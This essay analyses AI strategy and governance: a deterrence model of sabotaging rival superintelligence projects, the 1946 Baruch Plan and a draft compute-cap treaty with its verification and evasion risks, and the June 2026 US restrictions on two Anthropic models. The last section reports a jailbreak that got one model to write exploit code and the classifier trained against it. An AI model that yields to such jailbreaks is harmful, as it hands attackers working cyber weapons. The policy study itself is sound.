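A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Its figures are invented and come from none of the authors in this debate. Let *p* be a rival's estimate of the chance that a project will succeed or run wild, *L* the loss it would then suffer, *q* the chance that sabotage works, and *c* the cost of sabotage, including retaliation. The rival attacks if

*q* × *p* × *L* > *c*

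With *L* = 100, *q* = 0.5 and *c* = 10, it attacks whenever *p* is above 0.2.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | *c* | *q* × *p* × *L* | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming project | 0.3 | 0.5 | 10 | 15 | Attacks |
| Modest project | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | Holds back |
| Modest project that looks alarming | 0.3 | 0.5 | 10 | 15 | Attacks by mistake |
| Alarming project that looks modest | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | Holds back by mistake |
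| Alarming project spread over many data centres | 0.3 | 0.2 | 10 | 6 | Holds back |
| Alarming project whose owner will retaliate heavily | 0.3 | 0.5 | 40 | 15 | Holds back |

False alarms and hidden progress both affect *p*, the rival's belief, which may be far from the truth. Dispersal lowers *q*, and a believable threat of retaliation raises *c*. A country that wants to race can therefore escape deterrence in several ways without becoming any less dangerous.

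Defences can also change which kind of attack a rival prefers. Suppose a missile strike works with probability 0.8 but reduces the rival's payoff by 40. At *p* = 0.6, sabotaging an unprotected project is worth 30 − 10 = 20 to the rival and a missile strike is worth 48 − 40 = 8, so the rival prefers sabotage. If better cybersecurity cuts the chance of successful sabotage to 0.2, sabotage is worth only 12 − 10 = 2, and the rival prefers missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise warns that once projects resist cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence depends on ballistic missiles alone, which is dangerously unstable.

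Planned defences can also prompt an earlier attack. Suppose a rival puts *p* at 0.25 and expects to learn within a month whether the project is dangerous (*p* = 0.5) or harmless (*p* = 0), with both equally likely. An attack today is worth 12.5 − 10 = 2.5. Waiting gives the rival an even chance of an attack worth 25 − 10 = 15, or 7.5 on average, so it waits as long as the project cannot finish in the meantime. But if new defences will cut *q* to 0.2 within that month, even the dangerous project will no longer be worth attacking, so the rival attacks now. This is a good argument for the paper's warning against sudden hardening.

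### Detecting a bid in time

Much of the published criticism concerns how a state would estimate *p*. In AI Frontiers, the magazine that Hendrycks edits, Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies would watch chips, computing power and data centres and miss advances in algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with R1, a strong model developed with much less infrastructure than American companies used. Washington could also overestimate a rival by interpreting chips stockpiled for a national cloud service as preparation for superintelligence. Better spying would not fully solve this, because an agent sent to measure a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

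Developers themselves have trouble predicting what a new model will be able to do, and they often improve it after training by giving it tools. David Abecassis makes this point in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to superintelligence. A foreign government would have to make the same prediction from a distance. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could demand inspections by threatening sabotage. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state cannot make a precise threat about activity it cannot see without inspections.

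Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM at least proposes communication and inspection to reduce the danger. They are right that these problems would exist without MAIM. But a government that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects is under pressure to act on weak evidence, because inaction would damage its credibility. Their argument therefore supports MAIM's inspections more than its threat of sabotage.

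Critics also doubt that anyone can draw a usable red line. Abecassis argues that by the time AI systems are doing all the research, very little time may remain, perhaps only days or weeks. A developer could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. OpenAI's automated research intern, for example, is clearly a step towards a recursion, but it falls short of one because it still works under human direction.

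Hendrycks and Khoja think that, on most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. In a similar case that Delaney mentions, Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead NATO to shoot down an aircraft, but the uncertainty still restrains it.

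These examples support the paper's argument less than it suggests. Someone who blacks out a country or flies into its airspace knows they have done it, even if they cannot predict the response. A company that automates a little more of its research each month may never take a step it recognises as a provocation. Vague threats can restrain people who know roughly how close they are to provoking a response, but here neither side would know that.

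### What sabotage can achieve

In the calculation above, sabotage either works or fails, but most of the critics expect it mainly to cause delay. Abecassis notes that developers who discover a corrupted training run can go back to an earlier copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges within its reach. Abecassis also describes tabletop exercises in which players acting for the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both sides, but he had yet to see unrestricted spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stop development altogether. This is weak evidence because the players had to guess what such attacks would do. Wildeford and Delaney add that companies could rebuild destroyed data centres or train their models elsewhere.

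Some of what the critics describe would still be useful. If sabotage delays a developer by a year, its rivals gain a year to catch up or negotiate. Sabotage can also destroy trust in the models themselves. Delaney points out that the United States might hesitate to use its own models for military purposes if it suspected that China had tampered with them. Hendrycks and Khoja make the related argument that a state that spends heavily on defences has less to spend on research.

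However, delay may not be enough to deter a developer. Suppose a developer values superintelligence at 100 and expects to reach it unless sabotage succeeds, in which case it would lose an investment of 20. With *q* = 0.5, the developer expects 50 − 10 = 40 from carrying on and nothing from stopping, so it carries on even though it knows the attack is coming. *The jackpot jinx*, a forum post, denies that MAIM settles into a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. With these numbers there is an equilibrium, but in it one side races and the other attacks. At the same odds, stopping would be the better choice only if the developer stood to lose more than 100, the value it places on superintelligence, in a successful attack.

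Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces an opponent that it will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that the punishment for succeeding would outweigh the benefits. Because sabotage does so little to prevent success, he expects states to fall back on punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which is much more likely to lead to war.

RAND's analysts doubt that states could credibly threaten even to sabotage each other's AI projects. Mazarr recalls that he, Rehman and Mueller saw no way for either country to hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watched the other with near paranoia. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 American policy review that left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think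 Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this blames the wrong side, because a state that seeks total dominance through superintelligence is the aggressor and a rival that threatens its project is defending itself. They also expect opinion to change as officials come to understand the stakes. But their view of who is the aggressor would prevent retaliation only if the developer's government shared it, and Americans are unlikely to regard a strike on a company's data centre as Chinese self-defence.

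Nuclear history gives some reason to doubt that great powers attack each other's projects as readily as MAIM assumes. The United States did not bomb the Soviet programme while it had a nuclear monopoly. In 1963 the Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear facilities and sounded out Moscow about it, but neither Kennedy nor his successor went ahead, and China tested a bomb the next year. Superintelligence might frighten leaders more than those bombs did. Still, the closer precedents for MAIM are attacks on states that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the strikes on Iran in 2025. The strikes on Iran also suggest that an attack can make a programme harder to observe, because inspectors lost track of much of the country's enriched uranium afterwards.

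### Resilience as an alternative

Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, is almost the opposite of MAIM. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields, so no country would gain absolute power at a single moment. Under his plan, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and give assurances that they do not intend to use AI to subjugate anyone. The United States would also invest in intelligence about foreign AI and keep up its own research. The main part of the plan is resilience, which includes stronger cybersecurity, dispersed and hidden data centres, and preparation for running essential services during an attack.

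In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop a similar approach, also based on what stabilised the Cold War. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare for rapid advances in an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it. A country that can survive the transition to AGI, whatever course it takes, has less reason to panic and keeps more options open.

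Resilience lowers *L*, the loss that a rival fears. If preparation cut *L* from 100 to 30, the rival would gain only 0.5 × 0.3 × 30 = 4.5 by attacking even the alarming project, so it would not attack. Resilience is therefore a promising answer to the fear of domination. It does much less to address the fear of collapse, because a society that can withstand a foreign cyberattack may still be helpless against a superintelligence that nobody controls. Dispersed and hardened data centres would also make such a system harder for outsiders to shut down. The last-month example suggests that the period in which a state builds these defences could be the most dangerous.

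Abecassis would keep deterrence but move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other states can see these more easily, and an attack on them would leave more time to spare. However, states would give up some benefits of advanced AI along with the danger. His version would prevent advanced AI instead of policing a race towards it, and so would be close to a treaty enforced by military threats.

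In December 2025 Delaney estimated how likely the original version was to come about. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thought it 60 per cent likely that China would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage. If that happened too, he gave a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down:

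0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

He presents the 25 per cent as the chance that AI development slows by six months or more. But by his own definitions, that delay requires only that China is afraid and that its attack succeeds, and the chance of both is 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is the chance that both happen and the United States also backs down. The difference, about 17 per cent, is the chance that China does serious damage and the United States does not back down, which is the outcome the critics fear most. All these numbers are one analyst's judgment.

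No government appears to have adopted MAIM. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, has urged policymakers to implement it, and American chip controls overlap with its non-proliferation pillar, but neither amounts to a threat to sabotage a foreign project. When Mazarr wrote his essay, neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking in these terms. American officials assumed that the United States was ahead and could stay there. Most accounts of Chinese thinking described a gradual competition in which using AI across the economy matters as much as having the best model. A government could prepare sabotage secretly, but this would not deter a rival that did not know about the threat.

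## Proposals for a treaty against superintelligence and the failure of the Baruch Plan

A treaty could ban everyone from developing superintelligence, so that no state would have to rely on sabotaging its rivals. The closest nuclear precedent is from 1946, when the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up to an international authority. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a rare moment when influential people in a state with a monopoly seriously considered surrendering it. They caution that historians know far more about the American side than the Soviet one.

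### The offer of 1946

Some scientists worried about an arms race before the bomb existed. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on controlling it. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but Roosevelt came away wondering whether Bohr was a security risk. After Hiroshima the idea won official support. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy. The next month James Byrnes, the secretary of state, authorised a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to study how international control might work. J. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who drafted the committee's proposal.

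The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946 assumed that inspection alone would fail, because a state with its own enrichment plants could always use them to make weapons. It therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's fissionable raw materials and carry out every activity with a military use, including weapons research. States could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the report's consultants wrongly believed could not be used in a bomb. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no single state would hold them all if the arrangement broke down. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in phases and continue its own atomic work until the authority existed.

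President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress trusted him. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Joshua Williams, 2005). By then he had changed the plan, partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report. His version left most mining and refining to private companies. A history from Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the original report as relying on transparency and cooperation, but Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, possibly including atomic attack. No great power could use its Security Council veto to block this punishment.

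Baruch also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had revealed anything comparable. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected that Moscow had only two things to bargain with, its uranium deposits and the state of its research. Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a hidden American veto, since the United States could have learned what it wanted and then withdrawn.

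Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. His plan did little to control uranium or research, so a state could have disarmed and kept the means to rearm. In December, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was understood as a refusal.

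Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have changed the result. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed targets in the Soviet Union to American bombers. Stalin opposed foreign inspectors anyway and had already committed to building a bomb. Many American officials expected their nuclear monopoly to last for years and wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

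The veto probably mattered little, though Baruch spent much of his effort on it. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all saw that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to act despite a veto, and their real choice would be whether to go to war. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) continues the history to the end of the commission in 1952 and the founding of the much weaker IAEA in 1957. The American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

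### Why the later treaty succeeded

Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. They infer that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. In their account, the NPT became possible because by the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other. Neither had a monopoly to protect, and both would lose if more states got the bomb.

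This explanation is persuasive, though it rests on two treaties with different aims. The Baruch Plan would have taken the bomb away from the only state that had it, whereas the NPT let five states keep theirs while they negotiated. The less ambitious treaty was bound to be easier to sign. Even so, McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, counts about 25 years from the first bombs to the NPT's entry into force in 1970. In that time, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all tested their own weapons.

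Boudreaux and colleagues think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability in AI would mean. Those who fear a collapse could answer that the powers are already vulnerable to the same danger, because a superintelligence that escaped control in California would threaten Beijing as much as Washington. But that danger is a forecast, whereas in the 1960s each government could count the other's missiles. A government can doubt the forecast and still believe it would benefit from building superintelligence first.

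### The calls for a prohibition

The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention and would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. It attracted less attention than an October 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on technological risks. The signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and under control, and the public firmly supported it. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign this statement, though they had signed the 2023 extinction statement, which described a threat without specifying a measure.

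Tens of thousands of people have called for a ban on superintelligence, including Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, cited their support in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026 while making his own case for a ban. He wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement, using export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation to deter countries outside it. He also says more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have called for binding limits, up to a ban.

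Miotti answers pessimists by noting that people once doubted nuclear non-proliferation too, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That record shows that states with nuclear weapons have refrained from using them, but a ban on superintelligence must keep everyone from acquiring it in the first place. By that standard the NPT has failed four times, in India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

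### The draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accept that a single failure could be fatal. Their draft begins with the prospect that superintelligence would kill everyone. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Any unauthorised training above the agreed limits would count as an attempt to build it, so inspectors would not have to prove intent.

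The limits depend on the computation used in training:

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The ban would start at a tenth of the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act, slightly below the compute used to train some leading models of 2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Al Ramiah and colleagues also choose compute, because tests for known dangers can miss unknown ones.

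Within 120 days, states would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. They would register the chips and update the register at least every 90 days. Companies could keep their data centres and run existing models under supervision, so the draft does not call for international ownership as the 1946 proposals did. Unlike the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, it would bar everyone, including an international authority, from doing the most dangerous work.

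The figure of 16 chips follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues assume about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second from each chip, more than in the earlier examples because they assume less precise arithmetic. At that speed, 16 chips would reach the prohibited level in

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6×10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3×10⁷ seconds,

or about two years. If algorithms improved threefold a year, then two years from now the same chips could match that result in about 80 days. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, training spread across many sites, and more efficient chips.

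An executive council, initially the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus, so each would have the veto that Gromyko demanded and Baruch refused. Other countries would get access to supervised chips if they joined, or face export controls and sanctions if they stayed out. States could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project that continued anyway, and this wording is broad enough to cover an armed attack. The restrictions might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving the problem of control.

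Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), also in Hatz's review, consider international control of the kind proposed in the Acheson–Lilienthal report, but acknowledge that it would require states to give up much of their sovereignty and has no modern precedent. Their less sweeping design, "NPT+", combines limits on the spread of the technology with norms for how the states that have it may use it. Signore Galilei likewise concludes from the events of 1946 that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Such a regime could reduce misuse and would require fewer concessions from the great powers. But it would leave some states free to develop the technology, and norms of use do not help if the system itself escapes control.

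### What inspectors would have to verify

Inspectors would need to know that they had found all the large clusters, that nobody was using them for prohibited training, and that nobody was doing prohibited research. To check that they had found all the clusters, they could count chips, much as nuclear safeguards inspectors count fuel assemblies. To check how the clusters were used, they could measure power consumption or rerun declared work to see whether it gives the same result. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so a cluster with slow connections would be suitable for running models but not for training them.

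Mauricio Baker's comparison with nuclear arms control supports cautious optimism about verifying such a treaty, provided that governments prepare in advance. They would need ways to check chips without exposing commercial or military secrets, and a partial inspection system that they could extend quickly once they wanted a treaty. Scher and colleagues, relying on estimates by Onni Aarne and others, expect secure monitoring devices for chips to take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to stay in the buildings that house the chips or check that the chips were switched off.

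A ban on research is much harder to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so the two powers could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in sensitive organisations. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it, is a partial precedent, as is the international centre that from 1994 paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. But the negotiators of the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because these were difficult to detect, whereas the draft bans research even though some of it can be done on a whiteboard.

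AI progress since 2025 has added another difficulty. Scher and colleagues focused on training because models at the time did not seem able to advance AI research much on their own. They warned that more capable models would require controls on how people run them, which would be more invasive than controls on training and perhaps unworkable. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have an automated research intern, which suggests that such models may be close. Once they exist, an inspector could no longer approve a cluster just because it was running an old model.

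### Evasion, concentrated power and lost benefits

A state might sign the treaty and then cheat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s or more, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be difficult to find. At the speed they assume, 1,000 hidden chips would reach the prohibited level in about 12 days. This would be a serious breach but not necessarily a catastrophe, because the limit is deliberately low and the same chips would need more than three years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The low limit therefore protects against cheating better than detection does, provided that the research ban holds.

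A state could also withdraw openly and use the chips it already has. Destroying the chips and the factories would give other states perhaps a decade to respond, but Scher and colleagues reject this because the world would lose the services that existing models provide. They accept a shorter warning to make the treaty more attractive.

Critics also fear that the agreement would concentrate power. Governments would track chips, read training data and watch researchers, and two governments would control the council. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but consider the present course worse, because an obedient superintelligence might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. They suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and multilateral controls as safeguards. Their comparison is fair if superintelligence is near and someone could control it. If it is distant, people would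 live under surveillance for decades to prevent a tyranny that was not imminent. This risk made the Copenhagen School wary of securitisation, and the length of the proposed halt increases it.

The loss of benefits is easier to limit, but it cannot be eliminated. Existing models would remain available, and the draft allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues also want research to continue on specialised systems that do not advance general abilities. However, many useful products depend on general models, and a hospital using one would have to do without its successors. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify this loss. Few people who accepted that number would disagree, but many governments do not accept it.

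### Consent and force

Scher and colleagues concede that neither Washington nor Beijing is worried enough to sign. They expect this to change once leaders understand the danger, and propose starting with transparency and other confidence-building measures. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* cites the strategic arms talks that the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1969 as an encouraging example of cooperation between bitter rivals. But those talks took place when each country could already destroy the other, so they fit Boudreaux's explanation and do not show that a country in the lead will give up its advantage.

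The draft avoids some of Baruch's mistakes. Both powers would register their chips by the same deadline, so neither would have to reveal its position first. Both could also use their own intelligence services to verify compliance. Americans would have to accept losing their lead in AI, which the authors list among the costs.

China would have reasons for suspicion too. The draft would halt research into better chip manufacturing and require both powers to approve transfers of chipmaking equipment. The United States and its allies lead in these technologies, so China would be agreeing to stay behind, and the United States could veto sales that would help China catch up. Boudreaux and colleagues see a similar unfairness in the Baruch Plan. Negotiators could offer China a guaranteed supply of supervised chips, but China would then depend on the countries that have restricted its supply since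 2022.

If a great power refused or cheated, the others would face the choice that Lippmann and Wallace described. During the American nuclear monopoly, several generals and writers favoured war to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to use atomic bombs on Soviet nuclear facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Even Bertrand Russell, long associated with pacifism, called for the United States to threaten war.

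Truman did not attack the Soviet Union, which Zaidi and Dafoe attribute to a war-weary public, misplaced confidence in the American lead, poor intelligence about the Soviet programme and the likelihood that the Red Army would overrun Europe. An attack on American or Chinese data centres today would also risk nuclear retaliation. A treaty would at least improve on MAIM by giving states an agreed line, since a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is far more definite than a rival's bid for superintelligence. It could also make the threat of force more credible against a small country that the United States and China jointly opposed. But it would restrain either of those powers only as long as that power's government believed superintelligence was more dangerous than falling behind.

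## The US restrictions on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026

No treaty yet limits which AI models a country may build or share. For 18 days in June 2026, however, the US government relied on export-control law to decide who could use two finished models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It cited foreign military intelligence as the danger.

### From Mythos Preview to the order of 12 June

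In April Anthropic had released an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to organisations it had vetted under Project Glasswing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026), Mythos found thousands of zero-day flaws, weaknesses that a program's makers do not yet know about. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Such findings can help defenders repair a system or attackers break into it.

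US intelligence agencies tested Mythos on their own classified networks. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner said that General Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency (NSA), had told him Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems ...". An unnamed official told the Associated Press that the model identified weaknesses within hours but did not necessarily exploit them. In both accounts, the agencies ran the test themselves and no outsider gained access. The NSA had made no official statement, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

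Meanwhile, the administration was deciding how much say it wanted before such a model came out. On 21 May, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order because he did not want to hinder the American lead, according to binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). The rejected draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). The order Trump signed on 2 June set the period at 30 days.

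Under that order, the NSA director uses classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to submit these models for government testing before sharing them with other trusted partners. A clause in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) rules out interpreting this process as authority to require a licence. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department required a licence for two models.

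Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners, while anyone could use Fable 5. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. The rules do not count permanent US residents as foreign nationals, so the order did not cover them. The order did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time. The company explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it therefore had to switch off both models for all customers.

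Access came back in stages:

| Users | Lost access | Regained access |
|---|---|---|
| The public, using Fable 5 | 12 June | 1 July |
| Over 100 approved US institutions, using Mythos 5 | 12 June | Approved on 26 June |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | 12 June | Cleared on 26 June for Mythos 5 and 30 June for Fable 5 |
| Other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, using Mythos 5 | 12 June | Still waiting on 30 June |
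| Users of Mythos Preview | Reportedly kept it | |

Fortune (2026) says the restrictions lasted two weeks, and S&P Global (2026) says roughly two and a half. According to the dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the controls lasted 18 days and the public had no access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Reports that some companies never lost access may refer to Mythos Preview. The order apparently did not cover that model, according to TechPlay's *Anthropic AI Model Mythos breached classified US systems within hours*.

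### The disputed jailbreak

The order followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts this account with that of Anthropic, which called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could write the same exploit.

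Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported it in an open letter, and the government has not published its own evaluation. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's assessment of the risk. When members pressed him on who had made that assessment, he cited CAISI. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers examined the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

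Officials may have had other reasons. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic denies that anyone raised this with it. The administration was also feuding with the company, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the order. However, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request on 26 June. The concern was therefore not confined to a company that the administration disliked, although Anthropic faced a threat of prosecution rather than a request.

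As a remedy, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that watches a conversation and blocks suspicious requests. By the company's own figures, the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming work more often. Anthropic also agreed to give the government earlier access to powerful models and to report malicious use. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026).

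Nobody had an agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic and its partners have since begun drafting one. It would rate a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much skill it requires, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would score close to zero on the first criterion.

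### When access counts as an export

American export law covers software and technical knowledge as well as goods. Under its "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. If an Indian engineer on a temporary visa reads controlled source code in San Francisco, the law treats the code as exported to India.

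Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. The government had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. This one cited a 2018 power to set interim controls on emerging technology. An expert quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said the Commerce Department had never used that power before. The letter also cited a rule on goods that might reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Bloomberg (2026) reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, whereas Reuters reported that he feared the models could be diverted to military intelligence in those countries. Both can be true if he named the risk in the rule's wording but offered no evidence. The rule concerns particular countries, but his letter also covered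 people from other countries, such as Canada.

It is doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks model weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But Fable 5 customers send prompts to a server and get answers without ever receiving the weights, so a control on weights would affect only the foreign employees who handle them. Some answers, such as code for an attack, might themselves count as controlled technology, but Lutnick's letter listed the models and not any type of answer.

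In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau advised companies that remote use of software, without any transfer of its code, was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the bureau lacked that power.

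The government could reply that access lets a rival copy a model by distillation, as Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to recovering a program's source code from its object code, the form that a machine runs. An expert can sometimes do this, yet showing object code to a foreign national is not a deemed export. The comparison helps Anthropic's legal case, but distillation seems to work far better in practice than recovering source code.

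A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June because its employees in Canada could no longer use Fable 5. It argued that the order exceeded the government's authority. It also argued, on free-speech grounds, that the model and its answers are informational materials, which Congress has shielded from some economic sanctions. The Harvard essay finds a similar protection in the export rules, which exempt software that its makers have already distributed widely.

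### Born secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted information even if it never crossed a border. It created a category called restricted data, which covered all information about making atomic weapons or producing the material for them, unless the Atomic Energy Commission had released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it was secret as soon as it existed, even if a private citizen had worked it out without seeing a classified document. Anyone who passed it on with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

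The 1946 Act covers a subject no matter who writes about it, and it restricts Americans without clearance as much as foreigners. Lutnick's letter covered two products of one company, and in principle every American could keep using them. An AI equivalent of the Act would cover any model above a set level of ability, no matter who trained it. The NSA's threshold for covered models could define which models those are, but so far crossing it leads only to an invitation to cooperate.

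A born-secret rule would also be much harder to keep narrow for AI than for nuclear weapons. Few people need to know how to design a warhead, but programmers routinely find and fix flaws in code, so a rule broad enough to suppress the dangerous skill would also restrict a good deal of ordinary software maintenance.

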